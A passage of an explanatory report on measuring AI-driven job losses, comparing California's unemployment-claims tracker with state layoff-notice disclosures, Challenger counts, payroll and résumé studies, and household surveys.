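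| 10,000 high-exposure job losses (illustration) | Extra claims a month | Largest monthly rise in the three-month average | Federal WARN notices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, at a few large employers | 2,500 at first | 840 | Yes |
| Over a year, through large layoffs | 480 | 160 | Usually |
| Over a year, at 500 employers that each cut 20 jobs | 480 | 160 | No |

If 500 small companies each laid off 20 people in the same week, the tracker would register as many claims as if one large company laid off 10,000. But small companies have little reason to time their layoffs together. Cuts of 20 jobs also fall below the federal threshold for a WARN notice, and about 12 claims per company would not have met the old federal program's minimum of 50. Without an announcement or layoff date to compare with the claims, researchers couldn't repeat the six-employer test.

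*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) argues that AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own are more likely to shrink staffs gradually than through mass layoffs. It combines data on job tasks, AI benchmarks and estimates of how fast each region adopts AI, so its conclusion is closer to a prediction than an observation. If the prediction is right, the lab tested its tracker on the kind of AI-related job loss that is easiest to find.

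## Checking the tracker against employer reports, payrolls and surveys

Unemployment claims capture only one way of losing work to AI, so the California Policy Lab wants people to read the tracker alongside other evidence. The main alternatives are employers' own explanations for layoffs, payroll and job-posting records, and national surveys. These sources seem to contradict one another, largely because they count different things. Employers publicly blamed AI for more than 140,000 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, and payroll records show employment weakening among young people in exposed occupations, but household surveys show no rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

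### AI on layoff notices

New York was the first state to ask employers whether technology played a part in a mass layoff. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the change in January 2025, and the state's labor department added the question to its WARN notices that March. According to the National Law Review, an employer ticks a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and must then name the technology. New York also requires notices for smaller layoffs than federal law does. Its rules apply to companies with at least 50 employees and can cover a layoff of 25 people, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025).

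More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box. Chance is not a good explanation, because if companies ticked the box 2 percent of the time, there would be only about a 4 percent chance that none of 160 would tick it. Either AI contributed to hardly any of these layoffs or employers didn't want to report it.

A bill in the New York State Senate would have the state collect and publish information on layoffs linked to AI. According to the bill's findings, the existing notice law does not identify such layoffs. That is true of the law itself, because the governor ordered the checkbox for reporting them.

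Connecticut enacted a broad AI law on 27 May 2026, which Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) summarizes. The law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), requires any employer that sends the state a federal layoff notice to disclose whether the layoffs are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change." This requirement took effect on 1 October. Employers generally file federal notices 60 days before layoffs, so most of the layoffs it covers could not begin before about 30 November. It is therefore too early to judge the results.

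The wording may make those results hard to use. Unless the labor commissioner's form separates AI from other technology, a "yes" could refer to a chatbot or a new packing machine. The rule also leaves out layoffs too small to require a federal notice.

The same act requires the University of Connecticut to study how the state could track AI-related layoffs and what further data its agencies should collect. The study is due on 1 January 2027, and a tracker like California's is an obvious option to consider. In his order, Newsom asked California officials to recommend changes to their own notice law, and New York's experience suggests that they would learn little from a checkbox alone.

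### Announced job cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US employers announce, with the reasons they give. Its *Challenger Report* for November 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts, up 71 percent from October. The AI figures below come from a Chinese news summary of the same report, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

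| Announced job cuts | November 2026 | January–November 2026 | Change from January–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US employers | 75,321 | 692,510 | −41% |
| Attributed to AI | 20,992 | 142,393 | +160% |
| Technology companies | 6,949 | 178,450 | +16% |
| Insurers | 5,711 | 13,921 | +133% |
| California | 12,200 | 137,050 | −21% |

AI accounted for 28 percent of November's cuts and 21 percent of the year's. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said the companies citing AI in November were "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies," according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced more cuts that month than in any other on record, including November 2008.

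If AI is displacing workers, it should eventually do so outside technology, so the insurers' announcements are worth following. Finance and Insurance already has the largest share of high-exposure claims of any industry in the tracker, so layoffs at Californian insurers should show up in the tracker's industry figures, though perhaps late. But one month of announcements is weak evidence, and they are still only plans.

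Some of the planned cuts are years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. CME Group warns that the Challenger count does not distinguish near-term cuts from those planned for much later. A company that has four years to make a cut can also achieve much of it by not replacing people who leave, which leads to few unemployment claims.

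A few large companies can dominate the AI count. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025) counted 48,414 job cuts that employers attributed to AI from January to October 2025, including 31,039 in October. November 2026 had more than 16 times as many AI-attributed cuts as October 2026, but actual use of AI at work cannot have changed that much in a month.

Challenger may be assigning some job cuts to the state where a company is based. Its count for Ohio jumped from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 in November 2026, the month of the announcement by Cincinnati-based Procter & Gamble. If so, the California figure includes some jobs that technology companies are cutting in other states and leaves out some cuts affecting Californians who work for companies based elsewhere.

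Layoff announcements have also been a poor guide to unemployment claims. In the first ten months of 2025, announced cuts rose 65 percent from a year earlier, to just over a million. Yet Carrier Management (2025) reported that actual layoffs stayed mostly low, at least through mid-September, and that economists' estimates from state claims data still showed a "no hire no fire" labor market. Labor market watchers told The Spokesman-Review that the count of announced cuts had historically been a "poor predictor of future labor market conditions."

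The tracker's statewide line could look nearly flat even if AI caused every job cut that employers attribute to it. If AI's share of announced cuts in California matched the national 21 percent, it would account for about 28,800 jobs from January to November 2026, or 2,600 a month. If 58 percent of those workers filed for benefits, the rate the California Policy Lab estimates for six AI-attributed layoffs, they would file about 1,500 claims a month. High-exposure claims run at about 50,000 a month on the potential measure, so these layoffs would raise them by at most 3 percent. AI's share may well be higher in California because so many technology companies are there, but doubling it would still raise claims by at most 6 percent.

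### What employers gain from blaming AI

The New York and Challenger counts cover overlapping periods but give very different results. Employers nationwide blamed AI for roughly 55,000 job cuts from January to November 2025, nearly 5 percent of all those announced. No New York employer ticked the box for AI from March 2025 to early 2026. The comparison isn't exact, since Challenger counts jobs and the New York figure counts companies, and a few large employers could account for most of the 55,000. Employers also have different incentives in the two counts.

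An employer has little to gain by ticking a box on a state form to say that machines replaced people. Doing so can anger staff, unions and customers, and may invite questions from politicians. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* mentions this risk to companies' reputations. Leaving the box empty has no downside for the employer, who can usually defend that choice. For example, if a company adopted an AI system last year, lost a client this spring and then closed a team, its lawyer can reasonably attribute the layoffs to the lost client.

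When speaking to investors, executives have a reason to attribute layoffs to AI even when it has taken over little of the work, or when they only expect it to do so later. A chief executive who blames weak sales or overhiring in 2021 is admitting to a problem, while citing AI suggests that the company will do the same work at lower cost. People outside the company can't easily check the AI explanation.

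So the New York count is probably too low and the Challenger count too high, but neither shows by how much. Details about the work AI changed would help more than another total. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger's firm and the labor data company Lightcast say that an employer's plan must name that work. If Dana's employer had reported that a chatbot now answered 70 percent of its billing calls, someone could at least check the claim against the company's call records.

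### Young workers on ADP's payrolls

Payroll records count employees, so they don't depend on how employers explain their staffing decisions. The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ millions of people, and includes only employers that remained clients throughout, so that new clients' existing employees weren't counted as new hires.

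The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the same scores as the tracker's potential measure. For each age group, they then modeled the number of workers that each employer had in each exposure group and month:

> log(expected headcount) = aᵢg + bᵢₜ + cgₜ

Here i is the employer, g the exposure group and t the month. The first term accounts for each employer's usual mix of jobs. The second removes the effect of anything that hits the whole employer in a given month, such as a lost contract or a funding shortage. The third, c, is the result of interest. It measures how headcount in an exposure group has changed since late 2022 relative to the least exposed group.

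The 16 percent relative fall in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs comes from this model. The estimate was 13 percent in the study's first version, from August 2025. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and were small or absent where people use it to help with their own work. Pay changed little. Stanford and ADP have since turned the research into a regularly updated dashboard, and by August 2026 the gap had reached 19 percent.

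A relative fall of 16 percent compares the most exposed young workers with the least exposed, so it can occur even if far fewer than 16 percent of the most exposed lose their jobs. If an employer's most exposed group shrinks from 100 to 94 while its least exposed group grows from 100 to 112, the relative fall is 1 − (94 ÷ 112), or 16 percent, although only six jobs have gone. A hiring boom in low-exposure work such as nursing care could widen the gap without any change in young programmers' employment.

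ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers, so the gap may be larger or smaller in the whole economy. The model also can't control for a problem that affects young people in exposed jobs at every company, such as a glut of computer science graduates. Critics who blame interest rates or a poor market for graduates raise versions of this objection. Even so, the study has an advantage over the tracker because it compares workers within the same employer.

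### Junior jobs at companies that adopt AI

The Stanford researchers did not know which employers used AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum inferred AI use from companies' advertisements for generative AI jobs. They used résumés and job postings covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 US companies from 2015 to 2025.

The paper's main comparison takes the change in junior employment relative to senior employment at companies that adopted AI, then subtracts the same figure for other companies. The numbers here are invented.

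| Change in employment | Junior | Senior | Junior minus senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | −4% | +6% | −10 points |
| Other companies | +2% | +5% | −3 points |
| Difference | | | **−7 points** |

The relative fall in junior employment at adopters from 2023 came mainly from slower hiring, while senior employment kept rising. Junior workers who already had jobs did not leave or get dismissed at a higher rate. This is the most useful result for reading the tracker, because a fall caused by slower hiring should produce almost no unemployment claims.

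People update online résumés late, programmers are more likely to post one than stock clerks are, and a job title is only a rough guide to seniority. Companies that advertise for AI specialists also tend to be large and technically ambitious, and may have changed their hiring for reasons other than AI. Companies that buy an AI product without advertising for specialists count as non-adopters, which would make adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are.

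### How headcounts fall without claims

The number of workers aged 22 to 25 at a company changes in several ways:

> change = hires + workers who turn 22 − quits − layoffs − workers who turn 26

Normally, only layoffs lead to claims. Suppose a software company employs 100 people in this age group and none under 22. Over a year, 25 of them turn 26 and 15 quit. If the company hires 40 replacements, the number stays at 100. If it hires only 24 because senior programmers now use AI for the simpler work, the number falls to 84, a 16 percent drop with no layoffs.

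The 25 people who turned 26 still work there, so the headcount of the next age group may rise. That fits the Stanford finding that employment held steady among older workers. The 16 graduates the company didn't hire can't file unemployment claims on that basis, because they didn't lose a job.

Even if the whole gap in the Stanford study came from layoffs, it would be hard to see in the tracker's statewide total. Suppose 300,000 Californians aged 22 to 25 would be working in the most exposed jobs without AI, and 19 percent of those jobs disappeared through layoffs between November 2022 and August 2026. That is 57,000 layoffs over 45 months, or about 1,270 a month. At a filing rate of 58 percent, these workers would add about 730 claims a month, or 1.5 percent of high-exposure claims. Young people file much less often than that, so they would add fewer claims than this estimate.

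### The Yale Budget Lab and the national survey

Household surveys can find people who never file a claim. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, has used the Current Population Survey to look for signs of AI since 2025. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues measured how quickly the country's mix of occupations was changing:

> D = ½ × Σ |sⱼₜ − sⱼ₀|

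Here sⱼₜ is occupation j's share of employment in month t, and sⱼ₀ is its share in the starting month. If 2 percent of all workers moved from office jobs to care jobs and nothing else changed, D would be 2 percentage points. The mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet, and it had started to shift before the release.

The Yale researchers also checked whether more of the unemployed were coming from occupations exposed to AI, as they should if AI were putting people out of work, and found no upward trend. Hyman and colleagues cite an update that used the January and February 2026 surveys as showing no nationwide link between AI exposure and unemployment, in line with California's statewide unemployment claims.

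This is good evidence against mass displacement, but weaker evidence about young people, because they are a small part of the survey and because it classifies unemployed people by their former occupation. A computer science graduate still looking for a first job has no former occupation, so they don't belong to any exposure group. A graduate who gives up and takes a job in a café counts as an employed food worker. The measure of unemployed people's exposure therefore misses much of the effect of slower hiring, as do unemployment claims.

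Broad totals are even harder to interpret. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but the unemployment rate fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The job count comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, so one can worsen while the other improves in the same month. Neither number shows which occupations lost jobs or why.

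### Unemployment and job starts in exposed occupations

Massenkoff and McCrory, the Anthropic economists behind the newer exposure measure, used the same federal survey to compare unemployment in highly exposed occupations with unemployment in occupations with no measured AI use. They found no systematic increase in the gap from late 2022 to early 2026. Anthropic sells the AI in question, so readers may want to check this finding against the Yale result, which supports the same conclusion.

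They also calculated how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations. This rate was about 14 percent lower in the years after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, with no similar fall among older people. The result was barely statistically significant, and a young person who didn't start such a job may have stayed in an old one, taken a different one or gone back to school. Still, it comes from a different source than the payroll and résumé studies and, like them, suggests a fall in hiring.

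Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method would detect a doubling of unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers, from about 3 to 6 percent. An increase that large would be obvious in the tracker. In California, with a labor force of about 19.6 million, it would add roughly 147,000 unemployed people. If they had all lost jobs and each stayed unemployed for four months, about 37,000 people a month would be losing work. If 58 percent of them filed for benefits, high-exposure claims would rise by more than 20,000 a month, or over 40 percent. For layoffs in California, claims could reveal a much smaller problem than this survey method could. But the survey also covers people looking for their first job.

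All of these studies depend on similar exposure scores. The Stanford and Yale researchers both used the scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and the Anthropic measure relies partly on labels from Eloundou's team. If the scores put an occupation in the wrong group, the same error will appear in several studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their scores were independent.

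### Denmark's linked records

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could plausibly affect, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff. Humlum and Vestergaard could link their record of who used AI to official data on jobs and pay. Nobody has yet published such a record for California.

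Chatbots were already common at these workplaces, and many employers encouraged their use. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time. Hyman and colleagues cite the study as evidence that companies adopting AI do not significantly change their employment patterns.

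The Danish study comes closest to separating AI from other causes, because it compares people and workplaces that used chatbots with those that didn't. It is also the most dated study here, since its surveys ended in 2024, before AI could carry out long tasks by itself. An employer can't easily do without a worker just because AI saves that worker 3 percent of the week. The results cover people who already had jobs, so they reveal little about applicants whom employers turned away. If AI lowered pay or employment across a whole occupation, it would hurt both users and non-users, so comparing them would miss the effect.

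### Reading the sources together

The evidence through late 2026 fits slower hiring better than mass layoffs. High-exposure claims have not surged statewide, headcounts and job starts have fallen among young people in exposed jobs, and the companies in the résumé study cut hiring without pushing more people out. AI may not be the main reason, since a weak market for new graduates could produce much of the same pattern. The pattern could also change if the insurers' and consumer companies' plans lead to layoffs in 2027. The table gives the pattern each source would probably show in each case if nothing else were affecting the labor market.

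| Source | AI causes mass layoffs | AI slows hiring | AI has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's tracker | High-exposure claims rise faster than low-exposure claims | Little change, or a small rise as laid-off workers search longer | Exposure groups move together |
| Questions on layoff notices | More notices, but ticks only if employers are candid | Nothing | Few or no ticks |
| Challenger counts | AI-attributed cuts rise, and claims follow | Cuts may rise if companies announce plans to shrink by not replacing people | AI-attributed cuts can still rise if AI is a convenient excuse |
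| ADP payrolls | Headcounts fall in exposed jobs, probably at several ages | Headcounts fall mainly among the young | Exposed and other jobs follow similar paths |
| Résumés and job postings | More people leave adopters | Adopters hire fewer juniors, and departures stay normal | Adopters and other companies look alike |
| Household surveys | Unemployment rises among people from exposed jobs | Fewer young people start exposed jobs, and more first-time job seekers are unemployed | No new gap in unemployment or job starts |
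| Linked records of AI use | Workers at adopting workplaces lose jobs, hours or pay | Adopting workplaces recruit less, while existing staff see little change | No difference between adopters and others |
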